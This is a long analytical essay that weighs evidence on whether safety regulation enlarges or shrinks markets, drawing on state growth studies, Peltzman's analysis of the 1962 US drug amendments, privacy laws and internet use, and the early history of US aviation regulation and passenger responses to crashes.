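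Viscusi (2024) reports that death rates from accidents at home and at work fell for most of the twentieth century, starting long before the US government created its modern safety agencies. Car deaths were a partial exception. A fall in deaths after an agency opens is therefore not evidence that the agency caused it, or that the agency did nothing, since the earlier decline might have slowed without it. Viscusi says the decline began before any government regulation, but Mulligan and Shleifer's data show that states adopted workers' compensation early in the century, so these laws may have contributed to the fall in workplace deaths before the federal agencies existed.

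Peltzman's argument is mainly about safety, but it also applies to adoption. As people get richer, they buy more cars and pay for safer ones, so sales and safety rise together with or without a rule. But the word "slowly" is a significant concession. If a rule brings a safer product ten years earlier, buyers who care about safety may also start buying ten years earlier.

Peltzman (2010), in *Regulation and the Natural Progress of Opulence*, adds that growth both produces the supposed benefits of regulation and hides its costs. The North's robot law reduced sales by 10 percent, but sales still rose by 8 percent in the year it took effect, and few voters would have blamed the law. Peltzman argues that this is how rules that make a country poorer can survive politically for a long time.

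### Trying to isolate the effect of law on growth

To show that law also affects growth, researchers need laws that local growth did not cause. Some of these come from the copying between states that Mulligan and Shleifer found. A state that copies a rule from its neighbours gets it earlier than its own market would have justified.

Ash and colleagues used this kind of copying in the study described earlier, which found that more legislation raised growth in US states between 1965 and 2012. They sorted state laws into topics with a computer program and calculated each topic's share of each state's law in the decade before 1965. To predict how much new law the national waves would bring to a state, they multiplied each share by the growth of legislation on that topic in the other 49 states and added up the results.

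Two of their checks test for reverse causation. First, legislation that a national wave would bring in the next two-year period did not predict growth in the current one, as it might have if the states exposed to the waves had already been booming. Second, the ordinary correlation between legislation and growth within a state was no larger than the estimate from the waves. It should have been larger if booms had produced most of the new laws, but other errors might have cancelled out the difference, so this comparison is only moderate evidence against reverse causation.

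The type of law mattered more than the amount. Provisions with conditions attached, which the program identified by words such as "if" and "unless", raised growth. Ten percent more of them added about 0.6 percentage points to growth over two years. Unconditional provisions reduced growth by nearly as much. Ash and colleagues prefer the explanation that firms hesitate to build a plant to suit a state's rules if they can't tell how officials will apply them later, and that detailed law reduces this fear. This is closer to the permission channel than to the trust channel, because it concerns firms' willingness to invest rather than buyers' beliefs.

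McLaughlin and Wong (2024) reached the opposite conclusion in *The Causal Effect of Regulations on Economic Growth*, estimating that 10 percent more restrictions reduce a state's yearly growth by 0.37 percentage points, when growth averages 2.4 percent. Their estimate relies on differences in regulation linked to a state's age. The economist Mancur Olson argued that stable societies accumulate interest groups, which obtain rules that protect them, so older states should have more rules for reasons unrelated to current growth.

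Using a state's age to estimate the effect of regulation works only if age affects growth solely through regulation. Olson's own theory suggests otherwise, because interest groups also form cartels and resist new technology, which could slow growth without any law. The statistical link between age and regulation is also weak, with a first-stage F-statistic of 4.5, where economists commonly look for at least 10. A test designed for weak links still ruled out a zero effect, but it allowed anything from 0.13 to 1.17 percentage points. The sample has 77 observations, and the simple correlation between restrictions and growth is close to zero, so the conclusion depends almost entirely on the argument about age.

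In 2001 a new government in the Canadian province of British Columbia promised to cut regulatory requirements by a third within three years, and made officials remove two requirements for each new one. It cut 37 percent. The old rules had specified the size of nails in forestry bridges and the number of par-4 holes on golf courses. *Regulation and Economic Growth* (Coffey and McLaughlin, 2022) compares 135 industries in British Columbia with the same industries in the other nine provinces, and estimates that the reform raised growth by 4.4 percentage points a year.

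Most of that estimate came from a 3.6-point fall in growth in the other provinces. Growth in British Columbia's industries rose by only 0.8 points, from 0.6 to 1.4 percent a year. When Coffey and McLaughlin built a closer comparison for each industry from the provinces whose earlier trends were most like British Columbia's, the estimate dropped to 1.4 points.

Two other problems remain. The government cut personal income tax rates by a quarter and abolished some business taxes at about the same time. Coffey and McLaughlin tried to separate out the effect of the tax cuts by testing whether industries that lost more rules grew faster. They found that these industries did, but they had regulatory data for only two provinces, and none for British Columbia between 1997 and 2003, when most of the deregulation took place. Slow growth may also have led to the deregulation, because voters chose the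 reforming government after years of it, and an economy often recovers from a bad spell whatever the government does.

British Columbia's economy grew while its rulebook shrank by more than a third. This counts against the strongest version of the view that regulation follows growth, since an expanding economy doesn't have to produce more rules if politicians resist them.

The positive and negative results could both be right. Ash and colleagues counted provisions in newly passed state laws, many of them copied from states where they had worked. McLaughlin and Wong counted the whole stock of restrictions, including agency rules. New laws that have worked in other states may help growth, while rules that nobody has reviewed for decades may hold it back. The restriction count also combines conditional and unconditional commands, and Ash and colleagues found that unconditional ones reduce growth.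 The two negative studies aren't fully independent, because McLaughlin co-wrote both and both use the same word-counting database. It comes from the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University that generally favours less regulation.

### Why a count of laws says little about one market

None of these totals isolates safety regulation. In Law and McLaughlin's data, religious, grant-making, civic and professional organisations had the most state restrictions, about 9,900 per state on average, compared with about 5,400 for chemical manufacturing. Ash and colleagues found a positive effect for what they call economic regulation, such as contract and licensing law, but it was only marginally significant and smaller than the effect of tax and spending law. They found no effect for social regulation. That term often refers to health, safety and environmental rules, but in their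 study it covers subjects such as family law and criminal justice, so the result is not evidence about safety rules.

Word counts also measure strictness badly. A statute declaring that "no person may sell an unapproved medicine" could close an entire market without using any of the five restrictive words and phrases, while a regulation that describes a form in detail might use them fifty times. McLaughlin and Wong acknowledge that more regulation is not always stricter.

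State economic growth is also too broad an outcome. If a new safety rule doubles or destroys a $200 million market in a state with a $500 billion economy, the state's output changes by at most 0.04 percent, which no study of state growth could detect. An average over thousands of laws would also hide the result that matters most here, that some safety rules enlarge their markets while others shrink them.

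## The view that safety rules cost more customers than they win

Critics of regulation usually argue about one rule at a time. They claim that compliance costs leave buyers with fewer products at higher prices, and that buyers can get most of the assurance they want without the state because sellers profit from being trusted. In the notation used earlier, they claim that c is large and v is small, and they need evidence for both.

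### Peltzman and the 1962 drug law

*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman 1973) is the classic attempt to measure both effects. Before 1962, the US Food and Drug Administration could block a new drug only if the manufacturer had failed to show that it was safe, and the agency had a limited time to decide. Starting in 1959, Senator Kefauver's subcommittee heard that companies were selling minor variants of old drugs at high prices by exaggerating what they could do. The 1962 amendments made manufacturers prove that a drug worked as claimed, removed the agency's deadline and put clinical trials under its supervision. Congress probably would not have passed them without thalidomide, which had caused deformities in babies born in Europe. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* notes the irony that thalidomide was unsafe, not ineffective, and that the agency had already kept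 it off the US market under the old law.

Companies introduced an average of 43.5 new chemical entities a year in the US between 1959 and 1962, and 16.1 a year between 1963 and 1970. A new chemical entity is a drug containing a single compound never marketed before, not a new combination or brand of existing drugs. Peltzman knew that a before-and-after comparison was not enough, so he forecast what would have happened without the law.

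He assumed that companies want a certain number of drugs on the market, N\*, which depends on how large they expect the market to be, and that each year they close part of the gap between N\* and the number already available, N:

new drugs in a year = k × (N\* − N)

To estimate N\*, Peltzman used the number of prescriptions sold and spending on doctors about two years earlier, since a drug then took about two years to develop. He fitted the model to the 15 years up to 1962 and found that companies closed about two thirds of the gap each year. The model explained 80 percent of the variation in that period. It predicted an average of 41 new drugs a year after 1962, but only 16 a year appeared. He attributed the whole shortfall of 25 a year to the amendments.

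### Did buyers value the added assurance?

Having fewer new drugs would be good if the missing ones were worthless, so Peltzman needed to know whether the amendments had made new drugs more valuable to buyers. He took that possibility seriously. Private firms might test too few drugs, because people can learn what is in a report without paying for it, and doctors might distrust a report that the manufacturer paid for. He reasoned that if the agency was filling that gap, demand for new drugs could rise by more than the cost of complying, and companies would introduce more of them, as the view that safety rules create markets predicts.

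Official proof that a drug worked apparently did not make the average new drug sell any better. In the year after their introduction, new drugs cost about 1.26 times as much as older drugs for the same conditions in 1960–62 and about 1.17 times as much in 1964–69, a difference small enough to be chance. Yet their share of prescriptions, in the categories where any appeared, fell from 10.7 to 6.4 percent. Some of that fall must reflect the smaller number of new drugs, so sales per drug are a better guide to trust. Those hardly changed, as each important new drug won about 0.1 percent of all US prescriptions both before and after the law.

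Demand might have fallen for a good reason, because the agency had stopped companies from exaggerating. Peltzman tested this by comparing new drugs' sales one year and four years after introduction. If doctors before 1962 had been fooled, they would have learned from experience and prescribed less of each new drug over time. The drugs of 1960–62 had an 8.3 percent share of their categories at both points, and their relative price fell only slightly. The share of the 1964–66 drugs slipped from 4.9 to 3.8 percent. None of these changes was statistically significant, so Peltzman concluded that doctors had not been badly fooled.

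He put a money value on this using consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they did pay. With a straight-line demand curve, this equals half the quantity sold times the gap between the price and the highest price anyone would pay. For one year's new drugs, the surplus was about $52 million a year before the law and $10 million after it. Before the law, early overenthusiasm had wasted only about $0.4 million in a drug's first year. Adding up the benefits over the life of each year's drugs, he estimated that consumers lost $300 million to $400 million for every year the law was in force, plus about $50 million because old drugs faced less competition. After subtracting the waste avoided, he estimated that the law was equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 percent on all prescriptions.

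Peltzman checked his results against expert opinion. Committees in Illinois and California had drawn up lists of drugs that their public assistance programmes would pay for, and these lists were no more likely to include drugs introduced after 1962 than earlier ones. Hospitals at first bought far fewer of the pre-1962 drugs than ordinary pharmacies sold, which looked like expert scepticism, but within four years they had doubled their purchases and caught up. The American Medical Association's evaluations were less favourable to his case. On his deliberately harsh reading, 16 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 were ineffective or no better than a cheaper alternative, compared with 9 of 94 from 1964–70. He wrote that an arbitrary quota on new drugs would have produced much the same results as the law. That seems too strong, since the share of doubtful drugs fell from 20 to 10 percent, although the numbers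 are small enough that the fall could be due to chance.

### Objections and replies

The decline in new drugs started before the law. Companies introduced 63 in 1959 and only 27 just before Congress acted. Peltzman replied that his model accounts for nearly all of this earlier fall, since companies had already brought out so many drugs by then. That is reasonable, but a model with three explanatory variables and 15 observations can fit the past fairly easily. Kefauver's hearings also began in 1959, the peak year, so some companies may have cut back because they expected a stricter law, in which case the earlier decline was partly an effect of regulation too.

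A more serious problem is that the model includes only the demand for drugs and leaves out the cost and difficulty of finding them. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, list several causes that it would wrongly count as regulation:

- Researchers may have used up the easiest discoveries during the 1950s.
- Thalidomide may have made doctors and companies more cautious whatever the law required.
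- Better toxicology made testing more expensive, and companies would have adopted much of it anyway to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits.

The economist Martin Baily had earlier tried to separate the effect of regulation from that of the exhaustion of research opportunities, and found that the 1962 law more than tripled the cost of developing a given number of drugs. When Grabowski and colleagues added five more years of data, the effect of regulation remained strong, but the effect of exhaustion became statistically indistinguishable from zero.

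The number of new drugs also fell in Britain, France and Germany, and Alexander Schmidt, a head of the Food and Drug Administration, took this as evidence that the slowdown was worldwide. Britain is the most useful comparison. It began reviewing drugs for safety before sale in 1963, decades after the US did, but did not require formal proof that they worked until 1971. British doctors and companies had experienced thalidomide directly, so caution should have reduced new drugs there at least as much as in the US. The US introduced 1.13 new drugs for every one in Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 in 1966–71. If Britain shows what would have happened without the amendments, they cut new drugs in the US by 54 percent. Peltzman's model gives a loss of about two thirds for 1966–71.

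The true figure could be higher than 54 percent, because US law also affected Britain. Many drugs sold in Britain came from US laboratories, and a fall in their number accounts for much of the British decline. British firms also developed drugs with the US market in mind. Grabowski and colleagues therefore regard the British comparison as conservative. I would not treat any single percentage as settled, but the amendments very likely had a large effect on the number of new drugs.

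The value of the drugs that never appeared is harder to judge, because nobody sold them. Peltzman inferred it from the drugs that companies did sell before 1962, which depends on doctors noticing within four years when a drug didn't work. An article published by the Cato Institute, which generally opposes regulation, gives a reason to doubt that they did. Doctors choose drugs without paying for them, and they learn little from their own patients without large controlled experiments, so they typically rely on what the manufacturer tells them. If so, steady sales could mean that a drug worked or that nobody had found out that it didn't. Peltzman has some evidence that doctors were learning, since the 16 drugs that the medical association's evaluations cast doubt on lost an average of 13 percent of their market share each year. His estimates also leave out safety, which he dealt with elsewhere.

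Peltzman's study is also limited as evidence about adoption, because it is mainly about innovation and the value of new drugs to patients, not how many people took medicine. He estimated that every 100 prescriptions for a new drug replaced about 86 for older ones. If that is right, most patients who would have taken one of the missing drugs took an older one instead. They may have been worse off, but they remained customers, and the total number of prescriptions fell by only a small fraction. Figures in Grabowski and colleagues' study imply that total sales of prescription drugs more than doubled in dollar terms between 1961 and 1971. As with the delivery robots in the earlier example, that growth doesn't show whether the law raised or lowered sales.

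Peltzman's results can be partly reconciled with Berger and colleagues' finding that official approval of a new use raised prescriptions by 25 percent, because Berger and colleagues studied drugs already on sale, whereas Peltzman's losses come mostly from drugs that never went on sale. Approval can greatly increase sales of the drugs that get it while the cost of getting it keeps others off the market. A rule that cut compliance costs without affecting trust would isolate that second effect. The closest example is a 2017 US reform that eased the rules for makers of generic drugs, which are cheaper copies of drugs already approved. *Peltzman Revisited* reports that significantly more generic makers entered the market after the reform and consumer prices fell. Cheaper copies discourage the invention of new drugs, but the gain from competition outweighed that loss.

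### Privacy rules and internet use

The best-known modern version of this argument concerns personal data. McQuinn and Castro (2018), in *Why Stronger Privacy Regulations Do Not Spur Increased Internet Use*, dispute the claim, common among US and EU officials, that privacy laws make people trust the internet and therefore use it more. They accept that some basic protection raises trust, and even that strict aviation rules, together with a good safety record, made people more comfortable with flying. But they argue that beyond a basic level of protection, trust stops rising while costs keep growing, so adoption first rises and then falls as rules get stricter.

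They published the report through the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank whose stated mission is to promote policies that accelerate innovation. Castro had already written in 2010 that stronger privacy laws result in less free and low-cost content, in a passage quoted in *Does Privacy Regulation Harm Content Providers* (2022). This background doesn't make the report wrong, but it is a reason to look closely at the comparisons.

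The evidence on trust comes from a 2018 survey of internet users in 21 countries, which McQuinn and Castro matched with a law firm's ratings of how strict each country's data protection was. Trust in the internet was 68 percent in both France and the US, 71 percent in Britain, and 70 percent in Nigeria and South Africa, where the rules were weaker. It was 90 percent in India, which had only limited rules. Among the countries with the strictest rules, trust ranged from 57 percent in Japan to 91 percent in China. McQuinn and Castro found that income explains much of this pattern, since people in poorer countries trust the internet more. ITIF's press release reports the higher trust in lightly regulated countries without mentioning income.

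One study compared use in the EU and the US around the "Cookie Law", a 2009 change to EU rules that required websites to get users' consent before storing tracking files on their computers. The US passed no comparable law.

| Share of adults | US | EU | Gain, US and EU (points) | Growth, US and EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using the internet, 2009–12 | 76% to 83% | 67% to 75% | 7 and 8 | 9% and 12% |
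| Using social media, 2011–16 | 50% to 69% | 38% to 52% | 19 and 14 | 38% and 37% |
| Shopping online, 2011–17 | 52% to 69% | 42% to 57% | 17 and 15 | 33% and 36% |

In a shorter summary, McQuinn and Castro write that use grew more in the US on all three measures, but their own figures show internet use growing slightly more in the EU between 2009 and 2012. From 2011 to 2012 alone, internet use rose 4 points in the US and 2 in the EU. The US led on social media and shopping in percentage points, but in percentage growth the two were level on social media and the EU was ahead on shopping. As with the delivery robots, a researcher can't tell from the data which way of counting gives the right counterfactual.

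The comparison is also weak on the other questions in the checklist. The US may not be a good stand-in for a lightly regulated Europe, because the law firm put it in the same "heavy" category as much of the EU. Britain partly enacted the rule in May 2011 and France fully enacted it that November, so the 2009–12 figures for internet use mostly describe the period before it took effect. Figures for social media begin only in 2011, so there is no earlier trend to compare. Smartphones were spreading in both places at the same time. McQuinn and Castro acknowledge that growth slows as use approaches its ceiling and that the European surveys leave out people over 74. Countries adopted the rule on different dates, which could have supported a proper staggered comparison, but McQuinn and Castro looked separately only at France and Britain.

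The data on the Cookie Law are consistent with no effect on use, a small increase or a small decrease. They make a large boost unlikely, but they give little support to the claim that the law reduced use. The evidence also comes from a rule on consent notices, which may never have given users much reason to feel safer.

Some of their other evidence is better. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, asked households without internet access why they didn't have it. Only 2 percent of all households cited privacy or security in 2008, and 1 percent did in 2017, so even a law that removed every such worry could hardly have raised access. But these worries do affect what people do online. In the 2018 survey, 12 percent of users said they had made fewer online purchases in the previous year because of them, and 10 percent had closed social media accounts. McQuinn and Castro also cite an experiment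 in which German customers bought DVDs from two online shops, one of which asked intrusive questions. At equal prices, neither shop sold more, and most customers chose the intrusive shop once it offered a small discount. People's stated concern about privacy may therefore be a poor predictor of what they would pay for it.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's much broader privacy law, took effect in 2018. Yun (2024), in *A Report Card on the Impact of Europe's Privacy Regulation (GDPR)*, reviewed 31 studies of it and found modest gains in data protection, but also fewer start-ups, less innovation and more concentrated markets. Small firms bore a disproportionate share of the compliance costs. These effects are mostly on sellers, and use may have risen. Compared with web users in the US and Brazil, EU users visited 14.9 percent more sites and spent 44.7 percent more time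 online after the law took effect. An effect that large from a privacy law is hard to believe, and other changes in European browsing could explain part of it, but these figures show no sign of customers leaving.

### How sellers produce trust without a regulator

The critics' second claim is that sellers would have supplied the assurance without regulation. Klein (1997), in *How Markets Produce Trust*, imagines a driver whose muffler falls off in the middle of Iowa. The independent garage nearby has little reason to treat her well, because she will never come back. A branch of a national chain won't see her again either, but the parent company wants her to use its other branches, so it sends inspectors posing as customers and deals with complaints. She can therefore reasonably trust the chain even though she knows nothing about the mechanic.

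Brands work in much the same way. A company that sells thirty tools under one name risks the sales of all thirty if one is dangerous. An unknown inventor can't offer that security, so Klein thinks the inventor will often do best to sell the design to an established brand. A shop also vouches for what it stocks, since it deals regularly with both the customer and the manufacturer. Warranties and payment after delivery shift some of the risk back to the seller. Insurers pay for accidents, so they have a direct interest in safety and can inspect customers or charge more for dangerous equipment.

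Other organisations sell information. Consumer Reports, a magazine that tests products, earns its money from readers. Underwriters Laboratories, a US testing body, charges manufacturers to test electrical goods and lets those that pass carry its mark. Klein argues that this exposes untrustworthy sellers, because buyers notice when an appliance has no mark. But a tester paid by the seller has a reason to be lenient, and one paid by readers loses sales when readers share what they learn. Klein also cites bond ratings, which companies pay for, but in the years before 2008 rating agencies gave top marks to mortgage securities that later collapsed.

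*Where Is the Market Failure Argument for the Interventions We Have?* applies the case for private assurance to medicines. It argues that reputation, certification and the threat of malpractice suits already discipline drug companies and doctors, and that if information about drugs is undersupplied, the government could supply it without banning every drug it has not yet approved. This is a good argument against assuming that a lemons problem requires a veto, but it doesn't address Carpenter's point that companies may run trials only because the regulator can refuse approval. If so, an agency without a veto would have less information to supply.

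Klein gives examples of private assurance but doesn't measure how much it raises sales. A field experiment in Uganda comes closer. Björkman Nyqvist, Svensson and Yanagizawa-Drott, in *Can Good Products Drive Out Bad?*, tested malaria drugs from local shops and found that more than a third of the shops sold fakes. A non-profit then began selling genuine drugs below the usual price in randomly chosen villages, and the share of existing shops selling fakes there fell by about half. A trusted seller can evidently reduce the sale of fakes without a new rule. But the non-profit was cheaper as well as more trustworthy, so the experiment can't separate the two effects, and it doesn't show that a company could profit by doing the same. Ordinary brands and shopkeepers also hadn't kept a great many fakes out of the market before the non-profit arrived.

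### When private assurance fails

Reputation deters only the harms that customers can detect and trace to the seller. Suppose a drug kills one patient in 10,000. A doctor who prescribes it to 200 people has about a 2 percent chance of seeing a single death, and may not suspect the drug even then. Reputation is an even weaker check on harm that takes twenty years to appear, because the company may have closed and its managers will have left. Buyers who don't know about a harm already trust the product more than they should, so a rule that makes it safer may not raise sales. The rule may help adoption more by preventing a later scandal, but a study that follows the market for only a few years would miss this.

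Private assurance also depends on courts, because a warranty does little for buyers if nobody can enforce it, and a safety mark does little if counterfeiters can print it. Klein's private institutions rely on the state more than his argument suggests, since he lists lawsuits among the buyer's protections and notes that Consumer Reports sues companies that misuse its ratings. In a country with weak courts, private assurance may be least effective where buyers need it most. But a public regulator there may be corrupt or short of money, so a safety rule wouldn't necessarily do better.

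Harm to third parties is a different problem because it can arise even when the buyer is well informed. A driver will pay for a stronger seat belt but has much less reason to pay for a bonnet that is softer on pedestrians. If the law requires the softer bonnet, the car costs more but the buyer values it hardly any more than before, so c exceeds v and sales fall. The critics are probably right that such a rule reduces adoption, but it may still be worth having because it protects people who are not customers.

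## Aviation and cars: safety rules or better machines?

A 2026 feature in WTOP's *America 250* reported the view that the turning point for US air travel was trust, more than faster planes or bigger airports, and that trust came only with safety standards. The claim concerns the years after Congress passed the first federal aviation law in 1926. Aviation also gained subsidies, a network of government beacons and much better aeroplanes in those years.

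### Who wanted the 1926 law

In 1925 the US had hardly any passenger airlines and no national policy on civil flying. According to Downs's *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*, the young airlines faced a sceptical public, inadequate aircraft, no liability insurance, and no airports or marked air routes. That year Congress passed the Kelly Act, which subsidised private companies to carry the mail by air. Downs thinks the Act made some kind of federal regulation inevitable by drawing big business into aviation.

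Much of the pressure for regulation came from the industry. According to the FAA, today's US aviation regulator, industry leaders believed that the aeroplane could not reach its full commercial potential without federal action. Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, called aviation "the only industry that favors it be regulated by the government". Downs considers this not quite accurate. Aircraft makers distrusted one another, and defenders of states' rights feared a federal takeover. President Coolidge appointed a board under the banker Dwight Morrow, which heard 99 witnesses, about half of them fliers. The board found that Europe was ahead in air passengers and cargo because the US lacked infrastructure. William MacCracken, a Chicago lawyer who had campaigned for federal safety rules, wrote much of the House bill and then became the first official to run the new system.

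Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on 20 May 1926. It required the Department of Commerce to license pilots, certify aircraft as airworthy, investigate accidents, designate airways and operate navigation aids along them. Only some of this is safety regulation. A beacon that guides pilots at night is more like a public road than a rule, because it makes air service faster and cheaper to provide. Even a perfect estimate of the Act's effect on flying would therefore combine the effects of licences and beacons.

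Firms seldom ask for rules they expect to lose money on, so the industry's support suggests that its leaders expected to gain more from regulation than compliance would cost. But they were also asking for free beacons and a single set of national rules. Established companies may have welcomed licensing as a way to keep out cheap competitors, as Leland warned. The lack of liability insurance suggests another benefit, unrelated to passengers' beliefs. Insurers can more easily price coverage for a certified aircraft with a licensed pilot, and an insured airline can more easily raise money.

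FAA's *The First Federal Regulator for Aviation* describes explosive growth before the law and widespread fear that unregulated aircraft would bring chaos to the skies. But fewer than 6,000 passengers flew on US airlines in 1926, so the law was not a response to a boom in passenger traffic. Legislators acted because they expected growth, as the North's legislature did with its robots, and they expected it to come from the mail contracts. A before-and-after comparison would therefore credit the law with growth that the mail contracts caused.

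### From mail sacks to the DC-3

Western Air Express put two passengers on each of its regular mail flights between Los Angeles and Salt Lake City on 23 May 1926, three days after Coolidge signed the Act. Christopher Klein, in an article on the History Channel's website, describes them sitting on mail sacks for more than seven hours. The government had not yet licensed a pilot or certified an aircraft.

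The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission puts US airline passengers at about 173,000 in 1929, almost thirty times the 1926 figure. Most were businessmen, and companies increasingly paid for their employees to fly. Planes could not fly safely at night and had to go around mountains. Passengers stuffed cotton in their ears to dull the noise. Crossing the country was still faster by train, and *Air Transportation and Travel* reports that a coast-to-coast flight could cost $400.

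Flying was also still very dangerous. The Heritage Foundation's *Airline Safety* reports 24 fatal accidents in 1929, and about one accident for every million miles flown in both 1928 and 1929. Given this record, passengers had little reason to believe that federal licences made flying safer, though they may have believed it.

The table compares these years with the later ones. The passenger figures from 1930 and all the fares come from the US Census Bureau's *Transportation Indicators for Motor Vehicles and Airlines*, which gives fares in 1978 prices. The safety figures come from Time's *Safety Upstairs*.

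| Year | Passengers (millions) | Fare per mile (1978 cents) | Passenger-miles per passenger death (millions) | Change in law or aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1926 | under 0.006 | – | – | Air Commerce Act |
| 1929 | 0.17 | – | – | – |
| 1930 | 0.4 | – | – | Air Mail Act |
| 1933 | 0.6 | – | 22 | – |
| 1934 | 0.6 | – | 11 | – |
| 1935 | 0.8 | – | 21 | – |
| 1936 | 1.0 | – | 10 | DC-3 enters service |
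| 1937 | 1.1 | 26.9 | 12 | – |
| 1938 | 1.3 | 25.4 | 22 | Civil Aeronautics Act |
| 1939 | 1.9 | 25.5 | 82 | – |
| 1940 | 3.0 | 25.1 | – | – |

The 1930 Air Mail Act changed how the government paid airlines. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, a plane with at least 25 cubic feet of mail space could earn up to $1.25 a mile, even if it carried no mail. A 500-mile flight could therefore earn as much as $625 before ticket sales. Passengers brought in extra money and extra mail didn't, so airlines had a reason to buy bigger planes and fill them with people. *1930s in air cargo*, a copy of a Wikipedia article on Kris Yotam's wiki and so a weak source, puts airmail at about 85 percent of US airline revenue in 1931 and passengers at about 15 percent. If that is roughly right, mail payments kept the airlines in business, rather than passengers' trust. Borenstein and Rose (2014)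 go further in *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?*, writing that government policy, not market forces, shaped scheduled passenger service in almost all markets.

The Douglas DC-3 had 21 seats, cruised at 195 miles an hour and cost less to run than earlier planes. EBSCO's *The DC-3 Opens a New Era of Air Travel* calls it the first aircraft that could earn significant revenue from passengers alone.

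The 1938 Act then extended the federal role in safety, air traffic and airlines' economic practices, according to EBSCO's *Congress Centralizes Regulation of U.S. Commercial Air Traffic*. Officials now controlled which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge.

Until 1938, the safety record does not fit well with the idea that air travel grew because people trusted it to be safe. Between 1933 and 1937, the number of passengers nearly doubled even though flying became more dangerous and the distance flown per passenger death fell by almost half. In 1936, when annual traffic first passed a million passengers, a 500-mile trip carried a risk of death of about one in 20,000.

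The years after 1938 fit the view that safety regulation grows markets much better. Airlines went from 26 March 1939 to the end of the year without a passenger death, and the number of passengers more than doubled between 1938 and 1940 while real fares hardly changed, which suggests stronger demand. Time credited the safety record to training, supervision, operating rules and technical aids, so regulation probably deserves some of the credit. But people may have wanted to fly more because the DC-3 was fast and comfortable, or because the economy was recovering from the recession of 1937–38. Steady fares are also weaker evidence about demand than they would be in a free market, because the 1938 Act gave officials control over fares.

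### A law with no untreated group

A national law applies everywhere in the country, so no region without it is left for comparison. Europe is a poor substitute because most other countries had government-owned airlines with their own subsidies.

Federal licensing under the 1926 Act covered only interstate and international flying, because Congress left flights within a state to that state. Downs reports that the states never used this power. In principle, a researcher could compare the two kinds of flying to test the effect of licensing, but the federal air traffic rules applied to everyone on the airways. Interstate flying would also probably have grown faster even without licences, because the aeroplane's advantage over the train was greatest on long routes between states.

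The earlier formula for the change in sales, (v − c)/(b + d), needs two more terms here. Let s be the subsidy per passenger, and let m be the gain from a better machine, counting both the speed passengers will pay for and the lower running costs. The change in sales is now

(v + m + s − c)/(b + d)

Suppose the growth in sales implies that the top line is worth $20 a ticket. A $15 gain from trust, a $5 compliance cost and a $10 gain from better machines would produce that figure. So would no gain from trust, a $5 compliance cost and a $25 gain from subsidies and better planes. Good fare data could separate passengers' willingness to pay from the cost of supplying flights, but could not show how much of that willingness came from trust and how much from speed. I can find no evidence for 1926 to 1940 that settles the question.

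The same problem arises in later decades. Between 1950 and 2000, passenger numbers rose from 19 million to 666 million, while fares per mile fell by about two thirds in real terms. Fatal accidents per million departures also fell, from 2.4 to 0.3. Lower fares alone would have produced a great deal of growth.

### What passengers do after a crash

Crashes give an indirect measure of how much demand for air travel depends on trust. If people fly because they believe it is safe, fewer should fly after a crash that shakes this belief.

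US airlines have lost surprisingly few passengers after accidents. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, estimated how far demand fell below its expected level after an accident. They found little or no effect before the government stopped controlling fares and routes in 1978, and weak signs of one afterwards. Savage's review of this research, *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, puts their estimate of the loss to the airline involved at 10 to 15 percent of one month's demand, or about 1 percent of a year's traffic.

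Savage calls the results from Taiwan similar, but they were several times larger. There the airline lost about 22 percent of its monthly demand for two and a half months, or more than half a month's traffic in total. Rival airlines also lost about 5 percent for a time, so some people gave up trips rather than switch airlines. All these figures may understate the reaction, because an airline may cut fares to fill seats after a crash.

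US regulators also grounded every DC-10 after an engine broke away from one operated by American Airlines as it took off from Chicago on 25 May 1979. The Air Current reports that the crash killed all 271 people on board and two on the ground, and that the grounding lasted 37 days. *After the Crash* used market-share data to estimate how many passengers then switched to other types of aircraft, correcting for factors that would distort a simple before-and-after comparison. It found no detectable resistance to flying the DC-10 less than a year after the accident.

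Total US airline traffic still rose by 15 percent in 1979, as fares per mile fell by 6 percent. National totals are therefore of little use for studying how fear affects air travel.

Passenger polls are an even worse guide. Arnold Barnett, in INFORMS's *When Boeing's 737 MAX Returns to the Skies* (2020), recalls that after security officers dragged a passenger off a United Airlines plane in 2017, 44 percent of people who knew of the incident said they would pay 30 percent more and accept a stop to avoid flying United, but United's traffic and profits rose. After two crashes killed 346 people and regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, a December 2019 poll found that only 20 percent of Americans would readily board it again. When it returned, United let passengers switch flights but soon withdrew the offer because "Swaps were minimal", a spokesperson told TravelGumbo (*Flyers OK with 737 MAX*).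 *A statistical analysis of the potential impact of Boeing 737 MAX crashes* also found no statistically significant avoidance in booking data from American Airlines and Air Canada, although it covered only two routes and could have missed a modest effect.

Fear can reduce flying for years. Ito and Lee (2003) estimate in *Assessing the Impact of the September 11 Terrorist Attacks* that the attacks of 2001 cut US airline demand by more than 30 percent at first, and that a drop of about 7.4 percent had not faded by November 2003. Slower airport screening may explain part of the lasting drop. Barnett's explanation for the difference between this case and that of the 737 MAX is that passengers could imagine another attack at any moment, whereas experts would let the MAX fly again only once they agreed that it was fixed.

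These findings could mean two opposite things. Passengers may not pay much attention to safety, in which case a rule that makes flying safer would win few extra customers. Or they may return quickly because they trust the regulator to ground a bad aircraft and keep it grounded, in which case the rules support a lot of demand that nobody notices until that trust fails. Crash studies can't show which explanation is right, because every crash they cover happened under a regulator. They also cover passengers who flew decades after 1926, by which time flying was ordinary and baseline trust was much higher.

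Savage's model explains why airlines might need a regulator to create trust at all. In the model, a passenger's benefit from a flight falls by the chance of a crash times θ, which is how much that passenger dislikes being in one, measured in money. Let p be the fare and S the chance of a safe flight, with H for the safer airline and L for the other. The passenger is indifferent between them when

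θ = (pH − pL)/(SH − SL)

Suppose one airline crashes once in a million flights, another crashes twice in a million, and the safer one charges $5 more. Choosing the safer airline lowers a passenger's risk of a crash by one in a million, so it is worth the extra $5 to anyone who values avoiding a crash at more than $5 million. But passengers can't see either crash rate, and if they think the airlines are equally safe, nobody pays the extra $5.

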